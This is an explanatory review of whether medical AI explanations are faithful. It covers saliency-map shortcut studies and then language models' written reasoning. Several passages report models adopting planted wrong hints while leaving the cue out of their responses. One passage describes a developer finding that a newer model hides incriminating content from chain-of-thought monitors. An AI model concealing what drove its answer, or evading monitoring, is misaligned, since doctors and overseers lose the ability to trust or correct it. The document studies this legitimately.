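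A heat map can't easily show a clue that is spread over the whole image. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays every time, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The reversal affected every pixel, so a heat map could not have pointed to it. The researchers noticed it only when they looked through the images themselves.

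In this case, the heat maps helped with a side question, and testing at an outside hospital exposed the error. Zech and colleagues also warn of a shortcut that outside testing might miss. Patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest drain when they are X-rayed, so a network could learn to look for drains. Drains are common in every hospital, so such a network might do well everywhere and still miss the untreated patients who most need the diagnosis.

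Later work tried to remove shortcuts during training. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) addresses one shortcut, the direction of the X-ray beam. Technicians often use portable machines, with the beam running front to back, for patients too sick to stand, so the direction can be a clue to illness. The researchers trained a pneumonia network so that its result did not depend on this direction, and it performed better at outside hospitals than a standard network. This method requires developers to know which clue to remove, and nobody at Mount Sinai had known about the reversed colours.

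### Ink around a mole

Dermatologists often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen before removing it. If many melanomas in a network's training images have ink next to them, the network may learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer.

In a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without pen markings, and ran the images through a melanoma-detection network. The network correctly cleared 84% of the harmless moles when they were unmarked but only 46% when they were marked, flagging the rest as suspected cancer. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked images, the false alarms largely disappeared.

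Heat maps in this study highlighted the ink, so they revealed the error. But Winkler and colleagues already suspected the markings, and the firmest evidence came from photographing the same mole with and without ink. Nothing else had changed, so the ink must have changed the score. A dermatologist with a single marked photograph would have had to notice the highlighting around the pen line, recognise it as a fault rather than a sign of the mole's border, and then disregard the result.

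### Maps that survive when the model is scrambled

A heat map can expose a shortcut only if it depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps do. The researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output end, and made a new heat map at each step. By the end, nothing the network had learned remained, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

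Maps from plain gradients, which measure how the score responds to each pixel, changed when the network was scrambled, and so did maps from GradCAM. Two other methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps from the scrambled network as from the trained one. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. With some other methods, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird in the map after much of the network had become random, although the map's underlying values had changed considerably. A map can therefore look convincing because the photograph has clear outlines.

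Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, a doctor could not learn anything from them about the link between the scan and the disease. The study used everyday photographs and small pictures of digits and clothing, however, and its results have not applied consistently in medicine.

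Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the layer-by-layer test to eight methods on chest X-rays. GradCAM passed again, but so did Guided Backprop, which had failed on photographs. This may be partly because of the pass mark, which required a map to change as much as maps of two different patients typically differ. XRAI, which was best at finding the disease, failed. A hospital that chose the method whose coloured area best covered the abnormality would therefore have picked one whose maps depended too little on the model's training.

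*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers another reason for the conflicting results. The outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. On specially built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object and passed. So a pass or failure on one set of images doesn't establish how reliable a method is on others, including a hospital's own scans. Saliency maps also can't be checked against a correct version, because nobody knows what the correct map for a trained network would look like.

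### Heat maps against radiologists

Since the correct map is unknown, many researchers compare heat maps with the areas that radiologists outline. For pneumonia, Arun and colleagues also tested a deliberately crude baseline, averaging the outlines from their training and validation images into one picture that they used for every patient. This picture matched the disease better than seven of the eight heat-map methods did. The exception, XRAI, scored 0.519 to the average picture's 0.465 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a network trained specifically to locate pneumonia scored 0.596. The average picture contains no information about the individual patient, but it does well because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the lungs. A heat map that vaguely highlights those parts can look right for the same reason.

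In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared heat maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' work. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and the researchers measured how closely the heat maps and a separate group of radiologists matched those outlines. GradCAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. For lung lesions, which are often small, it was 76.2% worse. For consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, GradCAM's overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists', and it was also better for areas of partial lung collapse.

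The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. GradCAM may have put the heat in the wrong place, or the network may have recognised patients with devices by something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in GradCAM.

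This limits what any comparison with radiologists can establish about faithfulness. Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains. A faithful heat map would highlight the drain and score badly against the radiologists' outlines, while one that covered the collapsed lung would score well but hide the shortcut. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a report on the study's publication in October 2022, mentions the hope that heat maps will let doctors see when a model is focusing on irrelevant spots. To do that, a map must show what the model used, even when a doctor would outline something else.

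*MedicalPatchNet*, a 2026 paper on a network that classifies an X-ray patch by patch, compares the network's maps with those from GradCAM and two related methods, using the outlines that Saporta and colleagues released.

### Several explanations of one prediction

If two methods highlight different areas for the same prediction, at least one of them explains it incompletely. Arun and colleagues found that even a single method can be inconsistent. They trained the same type of network twice on the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) images and compared each patient's two maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The most consistent method scored 0.64 and the least consistent 0.18. The two networks may have learned to use somewhat different evidence, which would explain why their maps differed. But a radiologist who saw the highlighted area move after a routine software update would have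 no way to tell whether the model's evidence had changed too.

In the most recent comparison, *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026), three networks judged whether small image patches of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients contained tumour. Costa da Silva then applied GradCAM, its extension GradCAM++, SHAP and two versions of LIME, which repeatedly hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the network's score.

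He measured the overlap between pairs of maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. If two maps highlight areas of equal size, a score of 0.52 means about half of each area lies outside the other. A pathologist who switched methods would often see a noticeably different explanation of the same result.

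Costa da Silva sees the higher scores as a good sign. GradCAM++, SHAP and one version of LIME work in different ways, but their maps overlapped by more than 0.65, and he proposes marking an area as high-confidence when at least two of them highlight it. Their agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one method produced the result. But he applied them all to the same networks and images, so if a network relied on a stain that happened to accompany tumours in the training slides, accurate methods would agree on the stain. He also left out every patch that the networks had misclassified, so the study doesn't show whether the maps agree, or help, when the model is wrong.

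He also found that the more accurate networks had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, with a correlation of 0.81, and takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of disease. The calculation uses 15 combinations of method and network, but there were only three networks, with AUCs between 0.968 and 0.987, which is too few to support such a general conclusion.

In the study, GradCAM++ matched the pathologists' outlines best, but SHAP did best on faithfulness. Costa da Silva measured faithfulness by blanking out the pixels each method ranked highest and recording how far the network's tumour probability fell. The average fall was 0.61 for SHAP, 0.57 for GradCAM++ and 0.44 for GradCAM. This test comes closer than the outline comparison to showing what drove the output, although a partly blanked image looks unlike anything in the training set, and that alone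 can change a network's output.

Computing time may decide which method is used in practice. GradCAM++ took 0.06 seconds per patch and SHAP took 14.2. A slide can contain 10,000 patches or more, and SHAP would need about 39 hours to process 10,000 on the hardware Costa da Silva used. He therefore suggests GradCAM++ for routine use and SHAP on request for uncertain patches. Pathologists would then usually see the map that best resembles their own outlines rather than the one that scored highest for faithfulness.

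Some developers still treat a sensible-looking map as proof of what a network relies on. The 2026 paper *ViTCNN* presents a network for several diseases, including cervical and breast cancer. An expert reviewed a subset of its GradCAM and LIME maps and found that they matched known signs of disease, and the paper concludes that the network relies on meaningful regions and not on background artefacts. The expert could confirm that the coloured areas contained disease, but the developers would have to add or remove artefacts and see whether the diagnosis changes to find out whether the network ignores them, as Winkler and colleagues did with the ink.

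## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached the diagnosis?

A language model can write its own explanation, so developers don't need to add a separate method such as GradCAM. Its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before or with its answer, often reads like a doctor's notes. For the breathless woman with the swollen calf, it might list the swelling and her recent knee surgery, add that both make a clot more likely, and conclude that she has a pulmonary embolism.

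All of that may be medically correct. But suppose her file also contains a referring doctor's remark, "probably a clot", and the model would have answered "pneumonia" without it. Then the remark determined the answer, and a chain of thought that mentions only the calf and the surgery is plausible but not faithful. Models learn from medical writing that usually lists risk factors alongside a diagnosis of embolism, so they can produce such a list whether or not those factors determined the answer.

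### Who writes the text, and when

The words a model writes become part of its input, so text written before the answer can influence the answer, but doesn't have to. If the doctor's remark already makes "embolism" by far the most likely conclusion, the model may reach it no matter what it writes first.

When a doctor asks a model why it gave a diagnosis, the explanation it then writes cannot have influenced that diagnosis. The model receives the case and the answer and produces a justification that fits both, as it could for an answer someone else had supplied. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a set of test cases for emergency department diagnosis, a model wrote rationales with the correct diagnosis already in its input, and a clinical review still found faults in some of them.

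One model can also explain another's prediction, as a synthesizer does when it summarises the agents' opinions. The explaining model receives the case, the prediction and perhaps the other model's text, but not the calculation behind the prediction. In the invented case of the man with the plaster cast, the synthesizer could have repeated the imaging agent's reasons word for word, but it had no information showing whether those reasons determined that agent's vote. The text, including any errors, does affect the next agent that receives it. A trace can therefore show exactly what the second agent received without showing why the first agent wrote it.

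Many recent models write a long chain of thought, then a shorter response to the user that includes a separate explanation. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out that the developers of leading commercial models withhold the full chain of thought. A doctor using one of these models usually has to judge its reasoning from the response.

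### Adding a misleading cue

To test whether a text reports what determined the answer, researchers can add a known influence and look for it in the text. The logic is the same as photographing a mole with and without ink. They ask a model 100 questions and record its answers, then ask again with one extra sentence, such as "Hint: the correct answer is option B", where B is wrong. Suppose 40 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 of those 40 texts mention the hint:

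disclosure rate = switched answers whose text mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

In the other 30 cases, a doctor would read an argument for a wrong answer with no sign of what had prompted it. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so a few of the 40 might have changed anyway.

Published rates of how often a model mentions the hint depend on which answers the researchers count. If the model also mentioned the hint in 50 of the 60 answers that did not switch, usually to reject it, the rate over all 100 answers would be 60%. The rate would still be 25% for the 40 answers that the hint changed, which are the ones that could mislead a doctor.

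Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran this test with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of all these cases, including those where Claude did not follow it. The other two models almost never mentioned it. The researchers looked for mentions with software that searched for particular wordings, so they may have missed subtle acknowledgements.

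Disclosure also depends on the type of cue. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 questions with seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, a highlighted option and a reference to a clinical guideline. Average disclosure was below 10% when the cue was background information that implied the answer, or a reference to the model's own earlier response. QwQ-32B, an open model trained for reasoning, disclosed the cue in up to 84% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the seven. These percentages appear to be shares of switched answers, although the paper's formula divides by all questions. Under that formula, QwQ-32B would have had to switch on at least 84% of questions, but it resisted the cues better than average. Outside medicine, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) similarly found that reasoning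 models mention easy cues more often than other models do, but rarely mention difficult ones.

Linzmayer and Elhadad used cues closer to what a patient's file might contain than "Hint: the correct answer is option B". They added either a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. They measured how often three models chose the wrong option on 8,627 questions and, on a subset of 1,153, how often the models' text mentioned the cue.

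| Model | Chose the wrong option after a fabricated claim | After a bare assertion | Response mentioned the fabricated claim | Response mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the fabricated evidence did, and the models mentioned it less often in their responses. For the two open models, the researchers could also read the full chain of thought, which mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of cases. So the chain of thought often contained the information, but the models left it out of the response. These rates cover all answers with a cue, and a model may mention a cue only to dismiss it.

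The models also gave more weight to some sources than others. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often when an authority asserted it, but only 4 points more often when the patient did. In a hospital, an earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis would therefore be a more dangerous cue than a patient's mistaken claim. Staff can copy that diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history.

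A response that doesn't mention a cue is hard to interpret. Among GPT-5.4's responses that didn't mention the cue, 61% adopted the wrong answer when the cue was a bare assertion, but only 2% did when it was fabricated evidence. A doctor would not know which kind of cue the file contained, or whether it contained one.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether another model could identify the misled answers. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the case without the cue, along with either the chain of thought or the response. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of normal answers, it caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers from the chain of thought. From responses alone, it caught at most 32% for any of the three models. For both results, its instructions described typical signs of a misled answer. The researchers had identified these signs from the same data, so it may perform worse on new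 cases. Without the descriptions, the 78% fell to 46%. A second model can therefore catch some of these errors, but it will miss most of them if the system passes it only the responses.

Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning is unfaithful if it omits the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states one position in its title and cites a reply arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. For example, a referring doctor's remark might lead the model to give the swollen calf more weight. The text could then report the calf's role accurately and omit only why it counted for so much. This is a reasonable point about the word "faithful", since any explanation has to leave something out. But if the answer would have been different without the remark, the doctor reading the text needs to know about the remark more than anything else.

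### Changing the reasoning

The cue test shows what the written reasoning leaves out. Researchers can also alter the reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) took chains of thought from 14 models, most of them small and open, and removed the answers. They then shortened the text, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, reordered the steps or inserted a neutral sentence, and had the model continue from the altered version. If the model had relied on the text, its accuracy should have fallen.

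Damaging steps in the written reasoning changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. The nine open models not specially trained to reason were also about as accurate without a chain of thought as with one. But the question stayed in the input, so a model could have worked out the answer again after a damaged step. Average accuracy can also stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

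Linzmayer and Elhadad tried the reverse and found that the written reasoning can affect the model's answer. They selected 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had adopted a wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each one at several points, attached the opening part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times, so the cue could influence the answer only through the partial text. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the text from the fabricated-claim runs, and nearly three-quarters of the way through the text from the assertion runs.

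In these 40 cases, the reasoning helped to produce the wrong answer but did not reveal where the error came from. A doctor might read a series of ordinary medical steps, each leaning slightly towards the cued diagnosis. The researchers chose cases where the cue had a clear effect, so the sample doesn't show how common this is. They also had no matching texts from runs without a cue, and a model may settle on its answer late in any text, with or without a cue.

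### Changing the facts of the case

If a model bases its diagnosis on a finding, removing that finding should sometimes change the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues had their three models give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

If a diagnosis stays the same when one reasoning step is removed, that does not prove the written reasoning is unfaithful. If a patient has a swollen calf, recent surgery and low oxygen, a model might use all three findings and still diagnose a clot if any one were missing, as a good doctor would. The researchers acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps influence the answer. They also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they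 spoiled right ones, but the models had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, so the correction rate is based on very few cases.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 exam questions and removed concepts the models had cited in their reasoning. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts removed. In one case, GPT-4o-mini cited a newborn's facial abnormalities and heart defect, among other things. Removing the heart defect changed the answer but removing the facial abnormalities did not, so only the heart defect counted as a cause.

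But the same model also changed its answer when the researchers reworded the question and kept all the clinical details. Across the six models, rewording changed about 22% of answers, almost as many as removing a cited concept did (23.3%). Some of the 23.3% may therefore reflect unstable answers rather than the importance of the concepts. Removing a concept also changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that this is because models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler possible explanation is that models are less certain when they are wrong, so any alteration is more likely to change the answer.

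Xu and colleagues checked the written reasoning as well as the answer. They reversed a symptom ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), changed the severity of a condition, or changed the patient's age or sex. They recorded whether the new chain of thought mentioned the change. The table gives the results for 11 open models. The 16.6% and 7.6% were calculated from the published totals.

| | Text mentions the change | Text does not mention it |
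|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Answer stays the same | 7.6% | 72.9% |

An unchanged answer was usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% neither thought the edit had clearly made a different option correct. About nine in ten texts did not mention the new fact, which is more worrying. When one question changed from acute to chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B again wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. Another language model judged the texts by meaning, since a model might take a change into account without repeating the word, and the 72.9% rose slightly, to 74.3%. The figure varied widely between models, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning had one of the lowest, at 51%. The researchers had not stored the text from the three commercial models they tested, so the result may not apply to the systems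 hospitals are most likely to buy.

Larger changes to a patient's record can have clearer effects. *EarlyDx* removed one type of information at a time from the input of a small model that writes a chain of thought. Without radiology, the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell by 0.37 for fractures and 0.22 for pneumonia. Removing the laboratory results had the largest effect on acute kidney injury, and the score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, fell only when the heart tracing was missing. The model's diagnoses therefore depended on the kinds of evidence a doctor would expect. This is good evidence about the model in general, but it doesn't establish that the written reasoning for a particular patient cites the finding that decided her diagnosis.

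### What developers report

Developers use a model's written reasoning to check whether it is misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this is harder with Astra than with its predecessor. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its written reasoning.

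Also in 2026, Anthropic gave a more favourable account of Claude Opus 4.8, calling its written reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". But reasoning can match behaviour without being faithful. If the chain of thought supports a diagnosis of embolism and the model then answers "embolism", the two match even if the referring doctor's remark determined both.

Neither statement describes a test of medical diagnosis. OpenAI's findings come largely from evaluations in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and a diagnostic model has no obvious reason to evade it. They still matter to hospitals because a newer, more capable model may write reasoning that reveals less, so a hospital would need to repeat its tests after an upgrade.

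### Checking the claims instead

A doctor may not need to know what determined a model's answer if she can check the argument for it. When a colleague suggests an embolism because of a swollen calf, she measures the calf rather than investigating how he came to the idea. Similarly, a model's text can point her to a finding she had missed, whether or not that finding influenced the model. Xu and colleagues call a chain of thought "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, but note that it may still help a reader check the answer.

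This defence works well when readers can check the text's claims against a source. It would have worked for the mountain sickness question, where anyone comparing the text with the question could see that the model had described the wrong form of the illness. It works less well for claims about how much a finding matters. For example, a doctor needs medical knowledge, not just the patient's record, to see that "a normal heart tracing makes an embolism unlikely" is wrong.

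*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found many errors of this kind in models trained on text from another model, a process called distillation. In the steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, the error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. Many of the faulty steps looked sensible because they named the right group of diseases or pointed to the correct option, but they exaggerated a link or wrongly ruled something out. Doctors who know the disease well might notice these errors, but they are also the doctors who least need the model's help.

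Automated scoring can do some of this checking. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, use a language model to rate medical reasoning for coherence, supporting evidence, invented claims, completeness and whether the conclusion follows. Ratings by three clinical experts generally agreed with the scores. Such a system could warn a doctor about an unsupported step, but it measures the quality of the argument, not its role in producing the answer. The chain of thought about the calf and the knee surgery could score highly even though the referring doctor's remark had determined the answer.

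Checking the model's written reasoning also cannot reveal what it leaves out. The doctor can confirm every claim about the calf and the surgery without learning that the model would have answered "pneumonia" if her colleague hadn't written "probably a clot". She might then count the model's answer as a second opinion in favour of an embolism, when it only repeats her colleague's. If she suspects this and the software allows it, she can delete the remark and run the case again several times. If the diagnosis changes, the model was probably relying on the remark.

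## How do clinicians interpret the explanations they are given?

Clinicians on a busy ward may look at an explanation for only a few seconds, and few doctors have time to test it by deleting a colleague's remark from the patient's file and running the case again. Researchers have studied what clinicians do with explanations through surveys, interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which a clinician says what she is thinking as she works through a case. Four recent studies of this kind had between five and 16 participants, enough to reveal habits but not to measure how common they are.

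### Checking the AI against one's own judgment

Clinicians in these studies often formed their own view of the patient and then checked whether the AI agreed. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, observed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including four physicians, three pharmacists and two social workers. The staff tried a mock-up of a program that estimates the risk that a patient's treatment will stop suppressing the virus. Many looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, because they use these numbers to judge risk themselves. One participant would open the explanation only if the program's risk level differed from their own impression. This saves time, but a clinician who works this way won't read the explanation when they and the AI make the same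 mistake.

Clinicians also trust a model more when it agrees with them. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online clinic. The psychologists used a model that recommends treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well."

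The comparison can also help clinicians notice what they missed. One fictional patient was afraid of bridges and heights but had low scores on the questionnaires that psychologists usually relied on. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and its chart showed that this was mainly because the patient had answered "yes" to a question about having a phobia. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer and could now confirm it in the record. The recommendation alone had prompted one of them to look again.

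Clinicians often search a model's written reasoning for a particular fact and stop when they find it, so even a faithful chain of thought may not help them. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) gave 12 US clinicians two complex cases of infection in transplant patients and let them consult a language model. In 70% of the encounters, the clinicians scanned the model's response instead of reading it in full. One participant described a complete antibiotic plan aloud, asked the model how to adjust a dose for poor kidney function, and stopped reading when the dose appeared, before the discussion of alternative treatments. They said they were looking for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

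The last five participants were instead asked to write a note like one they would send to a specialist, then use it as the model's prompt. They examined the responses more critically than the first seven had, and one objected that the model had listed an assessment of the patient's circulation as a treatment step. Writing the note may have made them think harder about what they wanted to know, but the two groups were also made up of different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

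Clinicians in this study preferred diagrams to paragraphs. One diagram showed how a series of checks, such as whether a drug works in the lungs, ruled out some of the antibiotics being considered. A participant liked it because "I can trace the reasoning instead of guessing how it got there." But the researchers had designed the diagram to present a recommendation, and they did not test whether the model had reached its answer by those steps. The participant could trace a sound argument for the drug, but the model might have selected it in a different way.

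### Reading the numbers

Some clinicians read a feature score as a cause they can treat. At the HIV clinic, one participant said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transportation, they would fix that first. Another imagined a patient with a 67% risk of treatment failure, partly due to homelessness, and said social workers could try to find the patient housing.

A feature score can't establish that finding housing for a homeless patient is the right decision, though it may well be. The mock-up's scores came from LIME and, like the lactate score discussed earlier, describe the model's predictions, not the effect of a treatment. Wu and colleagues report that the model's training data also left out housing. If homeless patients miss more appointments, a model without housing data may assign some of their risk to the missed appointments. A clinic that responded by sending reminders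 would then fail to address the main problem, the lack of housing.

The Danish psychologists were more aware of the difference. They accepted that a patient's answers could be statistically linked to a treatment, but wanted to know why. One complained that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". Kelly and colleagues suggest letting clinicians change one answer and see how the prediction changes. This would help them learn how the model behaves, but they would still need medical evidence to know whether the item causes the illness.

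The psychologists also had trouble with measures of certainty. The Danish model produced 100 slightly different predictions for each patient, with small parts of the model randomly switched off each time, and the screen showed their spread as a wide or narrow shape. The researchers defined "confidence" as the predicted probability and "uncertainty" as the width of the spread. The psychologists often confused the two words but generally read the shapes correctly. One said that a probability of 70% would be sufficient if there wasn't much uncertainty.

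The US clinicians wanted a clear choice. One told Rahdari and colleagues, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence." Yet they reacted most favourably to a screen design that gave each antibiotic a numerical score, such as 99 for the leading drug. They seem to have objected less to numbers than to having to decide what a middling number meant. A design that always shows one drug well ahead of the others may please them most when the evidence is least clear.

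### When two explanations conflict

Different explanation methods often highlight different evidence for the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports how 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians, seven doctors and seven nurses, responded to such conflicts. The researchers interviewed them about a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient will deteriorate enough to trigger the hospital's early-warning alarm.

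Each clinician saw two patients, with two explanations for each, produced by different methods. Each explanation listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that set off the alarm first, while the other did not list it. For the second patient, both methods listed the vital sign but ranked it differently.

The conflicts did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the predictions were accurate. Twelve of the 14 described an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed with everything else they knew. A doctor who reviews the patient can check both breathing and blood pressure, whichever the program lists first. One senior doctor pointed out that clinicians often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Six participants said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

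Conflicting or irrelevant factors could still do harm. Three participants warned that ambiguous factors might confuse them, and one doctor said that information out of context could make them less certain. Another preferred one method's explanation because it "fits with my ground truth". This made the explanation plausible to them, but the less familiar one might have described the model more faithfully. The researchers similarly assumed that an explanation was more correct if it included the vital sign that set off the alarm, but the model made its prediction before the alarm and could have relied on something else.

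Every prediction in the study was correct, so the clinicians' tolerance of conflicting explanations is hard to apply to a real ward, where a nurse who receives an alert doesn't yet know whether it is accurate. Conflicting explanations might be a sign that a prediction is unreliable, but the study could not test this. Conflict may also matter more for a diagnosis than for an alert. If one explanation points to the heart and another to the lungs, a doctor could order different tests depending on which she follows, whereas she would check on the patient after an alert whichever explanation she read.

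Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations become less important as clinicians gain experience with a tool. But they interviewed each of the 14 clinicians once, and none reported using AI-driven decision support in their work, so the conclusion is based on what the clinicians expected to happen.

### What raises and lowers trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies found in a March 2023 search. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two. They tended to raise trust when they were clear, short and relevant to the clinical decision, and to lower it when they were complex or contradictory.

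The two studies with mixed results came from the same British team, which examined how physicians and pharmacists used AI advice on cancer drugs. Some participants skipped explanations because they seemed long, redundant or irrelevant to the patient. Others misunderstood them, or consulted them only to confirm a decision they had already made. In the second study, the explanations that 41 practitioners found easiest to follow were similar past cases and statements of what would have changed the recommendation. Explanations also made them more willing to accept the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right.

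The count of five, three and two is weak evidence about how often explanations work. One of the five positive studies surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to use them. Physicians who already liked AI might have given favourable answers to both questions. Another positive study did not report how many clinicians took part, and one of the studies with no clear effect had only two physicians. The studies also measured trust differently, for example as confidence in a diagnosis or as the intention to use a tool. None tried to establish how much trust was appropriate.

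A later experiment measured trust case by case. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images of melanomas and harmless moles. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. The AI looked for features from a list compiled for dermatologists, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two signs of it. Its explanation named the features and outlined them on the image.

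The clinicians rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 10. Trust rose by an average of 17.5% when the AI added its explanation. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses also rose, by 12.3%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Since the explanations came in the last phase, growing familiarity with the AI may account for some of the increase.

Chanda and colleagues expected clinicians to trust the AI more when it gave the same reasons as they did. In the first phase, the clinicians had chosen features from the same list to justify their own diagnoses, so the researchers could calculate the overlap in features with the Dice coefficient. Costa da Silva used the same coefficient to calculate the overlap in area between heat maps.

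If a clinician chose three features and the AI chose two, with one in common, the overlap would be 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.4. The researchers then compared overlap with trust for images on which the clinician and the AI had given the same diagnosis. The correlation was statistically significant but very small, at 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how the trust scores ranked.

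The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas alone and slightly negative, at −0.1, for harmless moles. The AI's most common explanation for a harmless mole was that it was a "melanoma simulator", meaning it only looked like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had chosen this description for most of the harmless moles, and the AI learned to use it. Many participants disagreed with the description, which may be why shared reasons did not raise trust for these images.

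Trust depended much more on whether the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. In the Australian interviews, 12 of the 14 clinicians said they would trust a tool more if it matched their own way of thinking, but the melanoma results suggest that agreeing with their conclusion matters much more than sharing their reasons. Clinicians' reasons also vary a great deal. The average overlap between the reasons of two clinicians who assessed the same image was 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the AI.

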